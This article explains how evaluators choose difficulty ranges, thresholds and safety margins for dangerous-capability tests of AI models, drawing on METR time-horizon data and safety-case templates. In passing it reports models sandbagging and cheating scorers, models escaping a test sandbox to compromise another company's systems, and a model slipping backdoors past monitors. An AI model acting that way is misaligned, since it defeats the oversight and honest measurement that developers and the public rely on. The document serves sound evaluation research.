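# Choosing difficulty ranges for dangerous-capability evaluations

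## What capability evaluations measure and why the hardest tasks give the weakest readings

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon or automating AI research. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent groups run them too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many leading developers have committed to basing their safeguards on their models' measured capabilities. The threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

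*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three methods of evaluating the risk of misuse by people: automated tests, red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model, and human uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with a control group who don't. Automated tests are easy to repeat and have broad coverage, but they don't capture the back-and-forth of a real attempt at misuse well. They are also the method for which evaluators have developed an explicit scale of difficulty. In the more demanding tests, the model works as an agent. Software called a scaffold gives it tools and runs it through a task step by step, and a program scores the result.

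### Four steps from a harm to a number

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, breaks a capability evaluation into four steps: specify a measure of the risk, construct a stand-in task, elicit the model's ability on it, and extrapolate from the result to the risk.

One of Redwood's concrete measures of risk is the number of backdoors, or hidden ways in, that a model inserts into a company's code each month. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends that evaluators also name at this step the harmful outcome, the actor who might bring it about, what that actor already has, and which bottleneck the model removes. For example, a model's explanation of uranium enrichment does very little for someone without centrifuges, but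 it may help a state with a civilian nuclear programme a good deal.

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real hospital to see whether it succeeds, so they use a safer stand-in task that calls on similar skills. They then have to show that the stand-in predicts the dangerous task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes doing this numerically. Evaluators would score how similar tasks are to one another, and extend a finding to a dissimilar target only after the stand-ins have predicted results on similar tasks, for example with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. This is a modest bar, because an R² of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the variation in those results unexplained.

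Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability on a task through prompts, tools, larger budgets or further training. In the backdoor example, a red team prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks the team can think of. The team represents whoever might misuse the model later, so the value of this step depends on how well the team compares with them. Redwood argues that a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber and outclass the lone-wolf terrorists they represent, but they do not outclass the whole open-source community.

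Evaluators have to extrapolate from a test result to the harm itself, and in biology the gap between the two can be large. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work itself. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for current ones. An evaluator who tests protocol writing still has to say how far a good protocol is from a finished experiment.

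Redwood defines a capability as an upper bound on how badly a model could score on the risk measure in deployment. But a test score directly gives only a lower bound on what the model could reach, since the model may be able to score higher than it did. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's test score and the score it could get with the best available elicitation. To turn the lower bound into an upper bound, the evaluator has to argue that this gap is small or allow for its size.

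### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while propensity tests measure what it is inclined to do. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats dangerous capability as the model's ability to move an adversary along a path to misuse. Whether harm follows also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output. Capability and harmful propensity don't always go together, since a perfectly obedient model may help a malicious user do something terrible, and a disobedient one may lack the skill to do any damage.

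In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in required both skill and a readiness to go well outside the assignment, and a score for hacking ability would not have revealed that readiness beforehand.

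Propensity affects capability scores because a test can only observe behaviour. A model with the skill may refuse the task, or it may imitate a mediocre human's approach, which Redwood lists among the ordinary causes of underperformance. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with requests that the public version would refuse. This prevents most refusals but does less about a model that complies and performs below its ability.

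### Difficulty and the success curve

An evaluator can say that a model handles easy tasks and fails hard ones only with a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the model. The most developed measure comes from Kwa and colleagues at the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). They give each task a human-time label, which is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes 9 minutes, and inferring the rules of a data conversion from examples and writing a script for it takes 56 minutes. Writing custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading simulator run thirty times faster takes 8 hours.

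METR gets most labels by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, then taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. These professionals have not worked on the project before, so a 2-hour label means that a new hire or freelance contractor could do the task in about 2 hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

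The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. From these results METR fits a success curve, which gives the model's chance of success at each level of difficulty. Write *t* for the task's human-time label, *h* for the label at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* for the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance of success *p* is

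$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the same curve as a logistic function of *b*(log *h* − log *t*). Only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters, so going from 1 hour to 2 hours changes the log-odds of success by the same amount as going from 8 hours to 16. METR fits the curve by finding the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

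For a model with *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1, a 15-minute task has a ratio *t/h* of 1/16, so *p* = 1/(1 + 0.0625), or 94%. On a 1-hour task, the ratio is 1/4 and *p* = 1/1.25, or 80%. On a 4-hour task, the ratio is 1 and *p* is 50%, whatever the slope. On a 16-hour task, the ratio is 4 and *p* = 1/5, or 20%.

The time horizon is the human-time label at which the success curve crosses a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. This model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. The horizon for a rate *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope, so horizons at high success rates depend heavily on the slope. If *b* were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between 1 and roughly 0.8.

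The time horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, not by how long a model can work on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A 50% success rate at the horizon can reflect a mix of tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails, rather than even odds on every task. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary by kind of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

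Human time is a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. Kwa and colleagues found that, among tasks of equal length, models do worse on messier ones, such as those where the environment changes or resources are limited. Nor does multiplying human time by a given factor always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does, and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. On this estimate, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The simple formula is good enough for seeing where measurements go wrong, but it is only an approximation.

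### Why readings weaken at the top

Suppose a second team uses better elicitation on the same model, which doubles its 50% horizon from 4 hours to 8 and leaves the slope at 1. The formula then gives the following chances of success.

| Human-time label | First team (*h* = 4 hours) | Second team (*h* = 8 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 67% |
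| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

On 15-minute tasks, the two teams' estimates are almost the same. On 4-hour tasks, they differ by 17 percentage points. On much longer tasks, both estimates are close to zero, and evaluators cannot tell from a run of failures whether a model needed one better tool or was nowhere near succeeding. Real improvements in elicitation may also change the slope of the curve, or help with one kind of task and not another. The pattern still explains why evaluators can agree about what a model does easily but differ widely about the limit of its ability. The boundary region is the range of difficulties near that limit, or near the limit of the task set, where estimates depend heavily on elicitation and analysis.

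Another problem with the hardest tasks is that there are few of them. When METR (2026) released an expanded task set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks had labels of 8 hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. The additions lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. Every task set has a ceiling, a difficulty above which it has too few tasks to measure a model.

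The labels are also least certain for these long tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the others. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from one another.

Elicitation is more likely to be incomplete on long tasks, which give a poor scaffold more chances to fail and can exhaust the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. This makes scores too low. Sandbagging, deliberate underperformance by the model, also lowers scores, and an evaluator cannot rule it out from a low score alone. Cheating makes scores too high. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring program to pass without doing the work, which is why METR has people review suspicious runs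 before it publishes. Because scores can be wrong in either direction, an evaluator cannot correct them by simply rounding up.

These problems mostly fade at lower difficulties. The reliable range consists of the difficulties at which repeated runs, reasonable analysis choices and further elicitation leave the estimate nearly unchanged. The natural advice is to report results from this range, but it may end well below the level that matters for safety. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out catastrophic harm from a model that completes month-long tasks (about 167 hours of human work), even if it succeeds only half the time. The January 2026 task set contained nothing longer than 30 hours, and METR came to mark any horizon above 16 hours on it as unreliable. The set has no data for most of the tenfold gap between 16 and 167 hours.

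Longer tasks raise the ceiling on what an evaluation can measure, but models have been approaching it quickly. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the task set it had released in late January as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed most of the tasks. An update in November added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), so the 16-hour mark applies to the older set. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who produced the update, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

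An evaluator can therefore end up with a reliable score for tasks that pose little danger and an unreliable one, or none, for the tasks that prompted the evaluation. Anthropic had this problem when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so it relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members to judge the model's capability, according to METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

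## Fixing the claim, the threshold and the safety margin before testing

A developer whose tests have saturated, as Anthropic's had, must choose new evidence just when it would most like to release the model. Evaluators do better to decide before they see any results what they intend to claim, which threshold they will compare the result with, and how large a safety margin to keep. The safety margin, which is the distance between the measured capability and the threshold, allows for error and later improvement.

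### Claims of ability and claims of inability

An evaluator needs only one sound success to show that a model can do something. Suppose a model breaks into a test network, and a reviewer confirms that it didn't cheat and hadn't seen the solution in training. The model then has that ability, even if the prompts or scaffold were flawed. Evaluators can therefore support a claim of ability with tasks from any part of the difficulty scale, including the boundary region. They still have to report how often the model succeeds, because one success in ten attempts matters a great deal if an attacker can easily retry, and much less if the harm requires dozens of such tasks in a row.

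A success is still only a lower bound on a model's capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this bound may be far too low, since a model may do considerably better in an unconstrained setting than on a narrow test.

A claim that a model cannot do a task rests on its failures, which can have many causes. Suppose a model fails a task in all ten attempts. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times running about once in twenty. A hundred straight failures would lower that upper bound to 3%. But all of those attempts used the same prompt, scaffold and token budget, so the 3% applies only to that setup. However many attempts the evaluator runs, they also need an argument that the elicitation was adequate.

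For a claim of inability, an easier task that the model would have to master first is often a better test than a task as hard as the harm itself, where a failure is least informative. Evaluators know much more about eliciting a model's full ability on short tasks. If a well-equipped model can't find a known weakness in a short program, this is therefore better evidence that it can't run a month-long intrusion than a failed attempt at the intrusion would be.

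However, the easier task has to be a necessary step toward the harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a stand-in task does not support a strong safety argument if the model can cause the harm another way. A model that is poor at finding software flaws might still get into a network by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

### A template for arguing inability

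*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a full argument for inability would involve for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use them. The template breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each, and lists "defeaters", the ways a claim could fail.

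The developer starts from the claim that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Experience shows what conventional attacks involve, so the developer can test for them. Nobody has thought of the novel attacks yet, so instead of testing for them, the developer commits to watching for them after release, revising the safety case if one appears, and taking the model offline in an emergency. This plan fails if harm spreads faster than the developer can notice it, or if commercial pressure stops the developer from withdrawing the model.

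Next, the developer describes particular attacks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the attacker is a data analyst or engineer with little knowledge of security. The worry is that the model could enable this person to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as skilfully as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest dangerous attacks, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. The developer may misjudge which attacks are easiest, partly because governments keep some methods secret.

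The developer then picks stand-in tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a vulnerable system. To set the pass mark, evaluators measure or estimate how non-experts and apprentices would score with only internet search. These baselines are hard to get right because study volunteers don't have a real attacker's motives or constraints. Evaluators under commercial pressure may also choose tasks that the model happens to do badly on, which is a reason to have outsiders check the selection.

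Evaluators can also miss a danger because of how they run the tasks. A human uplift trial can overlook an attacker who can program and builds an agent that does better than any conversation with the model would, so Goemans and colleagues want automated tests as well.

Finally, the developer has to show that poor elicitation doesn't explain the low score. Modest effort is enough if the assumed attacker is an amateur, but the developer has to use the best known methods if it is a sophisticated group. Even those methods leave two gaps. Other groups may keep their improvements secret, and a state may hold private data on software weaknesses that would make its further training far more effective than the evaluators'. Goemans and colleagues can't close either gap, so they propose a conservative threshold, set low enough that a later rise in performance would not make the model dangerous.

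The conclusion holds only if every step does. The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. If a safety case rested on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

They also state the overall limit on risk in words, because they judged in 2024 that nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) instead derives thresholds for misuse from expected harm. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but acknowledges important uncertainties in the numbers. For biology, it lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack. For automated AI research, the proposed threshold depends on how much AI progress speeds up. A numerical threshold is easier to test against than a verbal one,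 but the safety margin also has to cover the uncertainty in the number.

### What people could extract and what the model could do by itself

The attacker in the template is a person using a model as a tool. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation, which covers this case, puts an upper bound on how dangerous people could make a model by prompting it, giving it a scaffold or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do by itself if something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that the testers never saw. The techniques overlap, but evaluators need different evidence to show that each kind of elicitation has worked.

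For misuse, the evidence is a comparison between the red team and attackers. This comparison can still favour the red team as methods improve, because a red team can read the same published research as a lone attacker. Evaluators can also give themselves an advantage by testing a helpful-only model and training it further, while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this kind of bound is possible in principle. But it depends on security, because attackers who steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can do everything the evaluators could.

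When the concern is the model's own behaviour, evaluators have no rival team to compare it with. Redwood suggests that they substitute a model prompted or trained to act at least as dangerously as the original might. For example, to set an upper limit on the number of backdoors a coding model could slip past its monitors, they would prompt or train a substitute to insert as many as it can. The limit is valid only if the original couldn't do better on its own initiative. It might do better if it has strategies its testers wouldn't think of, or if it holds back during the test.

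A single test can therefore support one kind of claim but not the other. For example, a month of work by a good red team may establish what a lone criminal could do with a model, but not what the model could do if it pursued a harmful goal itself.

### The case against upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached a model's limit. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several, so the original 5% was far below its limit. A model may also learn a missing skill during the task, from the material it is given.

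They are equally doubtful about forecasts of future models. Developers look for precursors, milder skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and rely on the gap between the two for warning. If the gap is smaller than expected, the dangerous skill can arrive between two scheduled tests. If a single advance produces both skills, even frequent testing gives no warning. When the risk is misuse, a developer could still catch the new skill before release. But a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could do harm during training or internal use, before anyone has finished testing it.

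Conservative thresholds and repeated testing answer part of this objection. A developer only needs to know that the model's limit is below the threshold, not where it is. If measured capability is far enough below the threshold, even a large elicitation gap won't put the model above it. Repeated testing shortens the time the margin has to last. Redwood describes this as treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones, with a new evaluation whenever scaffolds or training methods have advanced. This approach works while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still restrict it.

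Barnett and Thiergart recommend conservative red lines, along with commitments to halt development when an evaluation reaches one. The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can know that a margin is big enough. They are right that testing can't prove that a model lacks an ability. But a developer can defend the weaker claim that, given how much elicitation has added in the past, the model is unlikely to cross the threshold before the next test. Developers have some record to draw on when setting the margin for human misuse, but its size is much closer to guesswork when the concern is a model that might use abilities nobody has managed to elicit.

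### How much later improvement has added

METR made an early attempt to measure these gains in 2024. It built agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The simplest could only run commands and Python code. The most complex had many more tools and generated eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored the eight actions, and the agent took the one with the highest score. METR ran the agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, which included repairing Linux servers, building simple web services, estimating unknown quantities and answering hard science questions.

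Most of the improvement came from OpenAI's post-training, the training a developer adds after a model has learned to predict text. It raised the success rate of a simple GPT-4 agent from 5% to 30%, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's own scaffolds brought the rate to 38%, but this further rise was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents did worse than METR's simplest one, so a careless choice of scaffold can easily reduce performance.

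The success curve gives a rough way to turn such percentages into a margin. With a slope of 1, the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal *h*/*t*, so at a fixed difficulty *t*, the time horizon *h* grows by the same factor as the odds.

| Change in elicitation or training | Success before | Success after | Implied growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's scaffolds on GPT-4 | 30% | 38% | 1.4 times |
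| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 | 5% | 30% | 8 times |
| Naptime's scaffold on GPT-4 Turbo | 5% | 71% | 47 times |

The conversion probably understates the factors because each set mixes easy and hard tasks. The true slopes may also differ from 1. Still, the factors vary widely. A model its developer has already trained to work as an agent may need only a modest allowance for better scaffolds, while one tested with a poor setup may need a very large one.

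METR's study could overstate or understate the gain from post-training. The team spent only a day or two on prompting the untrained version of GPT-4, which may exaggerate the gain. It also favoured tasks that would separate the agents. But it lacked full access to the weights and skipped several obvious techniques. Dangerous skills might also leave more room for easy gains than these everyday tasks, since developers have worked less on improving them.

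Better evidence comes from November 2025, when METR estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimate fell below an hour, although the task sets were not identical. Raising the token budget beyond 5 million made only a modest difference. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, 1.3 times the original. Counting cheating runs as successes would have raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, 1.4 times the original.

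Statistical error was larger than either correction. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 5 hours 50 minutes, 2.2 times the estimate. None of these checks could reveal an elicitation method that METR didn't know about, so METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently.

Models also change after a test. In 2026, after publishing results for an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received a newer one. The newer version did better on cyber tasks and was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. A safety margin that allows only for better elicitation of the same model might not cover an upgrade like this.

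### Why the margin comes before the score

A developer that chooses its margin after seeing the score can nearly always find one that the model satisfies. If the threshold is 40 hours and the model reaches 30, someone will argue that a 10-hour margin is enough. Barnett and Thiergart expect strong economic and political pressure at this point to accept quick fixes and to dismiss the result because the science of evaluation is immature. If the developer writes the margin down before testing, outsiders can see whether it kept to it, although the margin itself may still be wrong.

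In METR's example protocol, also from 2024, the developer states what probability of catastrophe it will accept, what score would make a catastrophe that likely, and how to adjust the measured score for whatever may happen before the next test. The adjustment depends on the decision at hand. A developer about to train a larger model has to allow for the extra computing power, while one about to publish the weights has to allow for everything that other people may do to the model afterwards.

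The protocol also covers noisy results. If the developer needs 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, but the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer can either rerun all the tasks, with a statistical correction for repeated testing, or treat the model as over the threshold. METR offered a deliberately cautious figure of 1 hour. If a model scored below that, even a further fourfold increase in effective training compute seemed unlikely to bring more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Models have long since passed that level, so developers now need a more detailed argument.

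A margin fixed before testing can still be revised later. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows for more frequent tests or a different alert threshold if rapid progress makes the existing margin inadequate. The developer can monitor the pace of progress without waiting for an unfavorable score.

### A worked margin

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 50% horizon of 40 hours and measures a new model at 4 hours. It expects horizons to double every 4 months, the faster of the two trends that METR considered for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Let *T* be the threshold, *h* the measured horizon, *D* the doubling time, *e* the allowance for missed elicitation and *s* the allowance for statistical error. The time until the adjusted horizon reaches the threshold is

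$$\text{months} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{T}{h \times e \times s}\right)$$

| Allowance | Adjusted horizon today | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 13.3 months |
| Factor of 2 for elicitation | 8 hours | 9.3 months |
| A further factor of 3 for statistical error | 24 hours | 2.9 months |

The unadjusted result suggests that the developer has more than a year. Two allowances, neither unusually large given the evidence above, reduce that to less than three months. Applying both in full is cautious, because it assumes that both errors run in the dangerous direction at once. But elicitation can hardly overstate the model's ability, because a real success shows an ability the model already has.

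Statistical error matters even more for the strongest models. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12, so the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate. Using 5.5 instead of 3 in the example would raise the adjusted horizon to 44 hours, and the developer could not claim to be below the threshold even on the day of the test. Cutting the factor from 3 to 2 through better measurement would add 2.3 months without any change in the model.

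The doubling time is also open to dispute. With a doubling time of 7 months, the slower of METR's two trends, the final figure would be 5.2 months. The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is slower still. He reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. This may be a good reason to expect less danger from a given benchmark score, but it is a weaker reason to schedule the next benchmark test later, because the developer set its threshold on the benchmark.

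METR used a more elaborate version of this calculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It resampled its data to get many plausible pairs of horizon and growth rate, projected each pair forward, and took the 97.5th percentile. It also moved the starting point back in time, in case OpenAI had similar models internally before the release. The worst-case horizon was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for catastrophe through automated AI research or through models that sustain themselves outside human control. The projection assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

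In the invented case, the developer must have new safeguards in place within 2.9 months. If the retest takes a month and the safeguards take another, the retest has to start within about four weeks. Testing only once every six months would leave the model without a justified margin for half of each cycle. The developer should also retest early when it has a stronger version of the model or a much better scaffold, because either could use up several months of margin at once.

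A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model if a later test goes badly, so the safety margin at release has to cover every improvement that other people will make to the model for as long as anyone uses it.

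## Choosing the part of the difficulty scale to report

A safety margin starts from a measured horizon, but a single success curve gives many horizons, one for each success rate. The invented model with *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, an 80% horizon of 1 hour and a 99% horizon of under 3 minutes. Reporting the 50% horizon makes the best use of a limited number of tasks, but those tasks lie near the limit of the model's ability, where poor elicitation can lower the score the most. Using easier tasks may avoid some of that loss, but it makes the estimate noisier.

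### Why test designers prefer even odds

Passing a task that takes a person 3 seconds doesn't help distinguish a model with a 2-hour horizon from one with a 20-hour horizon, because both would almost certainly pass it. Tasks that a model passes about half the time are much more useful, because a small change in the horizon noticeably changes the pass rate.

Statisticians measure this usefulness as Fisher information, which is how precisely one result pins down an unknown quantity. On the success curve, a small increase in log *h* raises the chance of success *p* by *bp*(1 − *p*) times that increase. A single pass or failure also varies by luck, with variance *p*(1 − *p*). The information per task is the square of the first expression divided by the second:

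$$I = \frac{[b\,p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = b^2\,p(1-p)$$

The information from each task peaks at *p* = 0.5. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes the same property for test questions, which give little information when a model will very likely pass or very likely fail, and the most when the outcome is most uncertain. Halving the slope *b* cuts the information to a quarter, so a model whose success rate falls off half as steeply needs four times as many tasks for the same precision.

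For the invented model, the formula gives these figures.

| Success rate | Human-time label | Information per task | Tasks needed to match 30 at the 50% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 0.25 | 30 |
| 80% | 1 hour | 0.16 | 47 |
| 95% | 13 minutes | 0.048 | 158 |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 0.010 | 758 |

Going down to 80% is fairly cheap, while going down to 99% takes about 25 times as many tasks.

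Exam designers have chosen questions on this principle since the 1980s, according to *Position* (2023), which argues for testing AI the same way. In an adaptive test, the examiner re-estimates the candidate's ability after each answer and picks the question that would be most informative about a candidate of that ability. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) applies this method to language models, with the test ending once the uncertainty is small enough. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that one fixed set of questions can hardly suit both a highly capable model and one early in training, which guesses words almost at random.

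METR can only partly follow this approach. In the standard statistical model behind adaptive tests, each question has its own difficulty and slope, both estimated from the answers. Kwa and colleagues instead base difficulty on human time and assign a slope to each AI model rather than each task, so that they can express ability in hours. They acknowledge that they lose the formulas for how much information each task provides. An evaluator using their method can choose tasks in the right range of human times, but has no formula for finding the most informative tasks within that range.

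Adaptive tests also estimate only the ability a model shows under the test conditions. If the prompts or tools are poor, the test will underestimate what the model can do, even if it chooses tasks efficiently.

### Errors that more tasks can and cannot reduce

Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks improving the scaffolds for OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran the other models on the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so they could have spent much more on computing. For these reasons they describe their results as a reasonable lower bound. Adding a thousand tasks would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have been a lower bound.

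Their confidence intervals have the same limitation. To produce one, they resample task families, tasks and runs thousands of times and measure how much the horizon changes. The interval therefore covers chance in the choice of tasks and the outcomes of runs, but not the elicitation gap. Even the variation from chance can be large. In its January note on the limits of the measure, METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR researcher who wrote the note had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

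Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a set that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's score. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

Statisticians combine the two kinds of error by adding the variance, which comes from sampling, to the square of the bias, which is the average amount by which the method misses. The square root of the sum is the typical size of the total error:

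$$\text{total error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,b^2\,p(1-p)} + \text{bias}^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks near the chosen level, each attempted once. Errors are in natural-log units, so 0.69 means a factor of 2. Adding tasks shrinks the first term toward zero but does not change the second.

### A worked example

Suppose the invented model would reach its 4-hour horizon with the best available elicitation, but the evaluator's setup is weaker. With this setup, the model's success rate is close to the best achievable on easy tasks but only a fraction of it on hard ones.

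| Human-time label | Achievable success | Share captured in testing | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 99% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% | 6% |

The evaluator finds the horizons by converting the measured rates to log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and interpolating between them. The measured rate is 76% at 1 hour, a log-odds of 1.15, and 35% at 4 hours, a log-odds of −0.62. A rate of 50% has a log-odds of 0, which is about 65% of the way from 1.15 to −0.62. On a logarithmic time scale, 65% of the way from 1 hour to 4 hours is 4^0.65, or about 2.5 hours. The same method gives the other two horizons.

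| Horizon | True value | Reading | Bias | Total error, 30 tasks | Total error, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 hour | 0.8 hours | −0.22 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 4 hours | 2.5 hours | −0.48 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 16 hours | 6.6 hours | −0.89 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The error columns are based on a known slope of 1. For the 50% horizon with 30 tasks, the variance is 1/(30 × 0.25) = 0.13 and the squared bias is 0.23. They sum to 0.37, so the total error is √0.37 = 0.61. The 80% horizon has a larger variance, 0.21, but a squared bias of only 0.05, so its total error is lower.

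With 10 tasks the order reverses. The 50% horizon does slightly better because sampling error dominates and each task provides more information about that horizon. The two perform equally well at about 12 tasks. With unlimited tasks, the 80% horizon would still be too low by a factor of 1.25 and the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.6.

None of these gaps is large compared with the total errors. With 30 tasks, the evaluator's estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.7 at the 80% level and 1.8 at the 50% level. Reporting the 80% level is a modest improvement and doesn't replace better elicitation.

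Small samples are common in practice. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long in 2025, when the best models' horizons were in that range. The range runs from the invented model's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon, so an evaluator using that set might have fewer than 12 tasks near either one.

Evaluators also rarely have equal numbers of tasks at both levels, because long tasks are scarcer. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that timing people on long tasks takes more specialised experts, who cost more and fail more often. If an evaluator had 30 tasks near 1 hour and only 10 near 4 hours, the total errors would be 0.51 and 0.80 respectively, and the case for the 80% horizon would be much stronger.

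### What the result depends on

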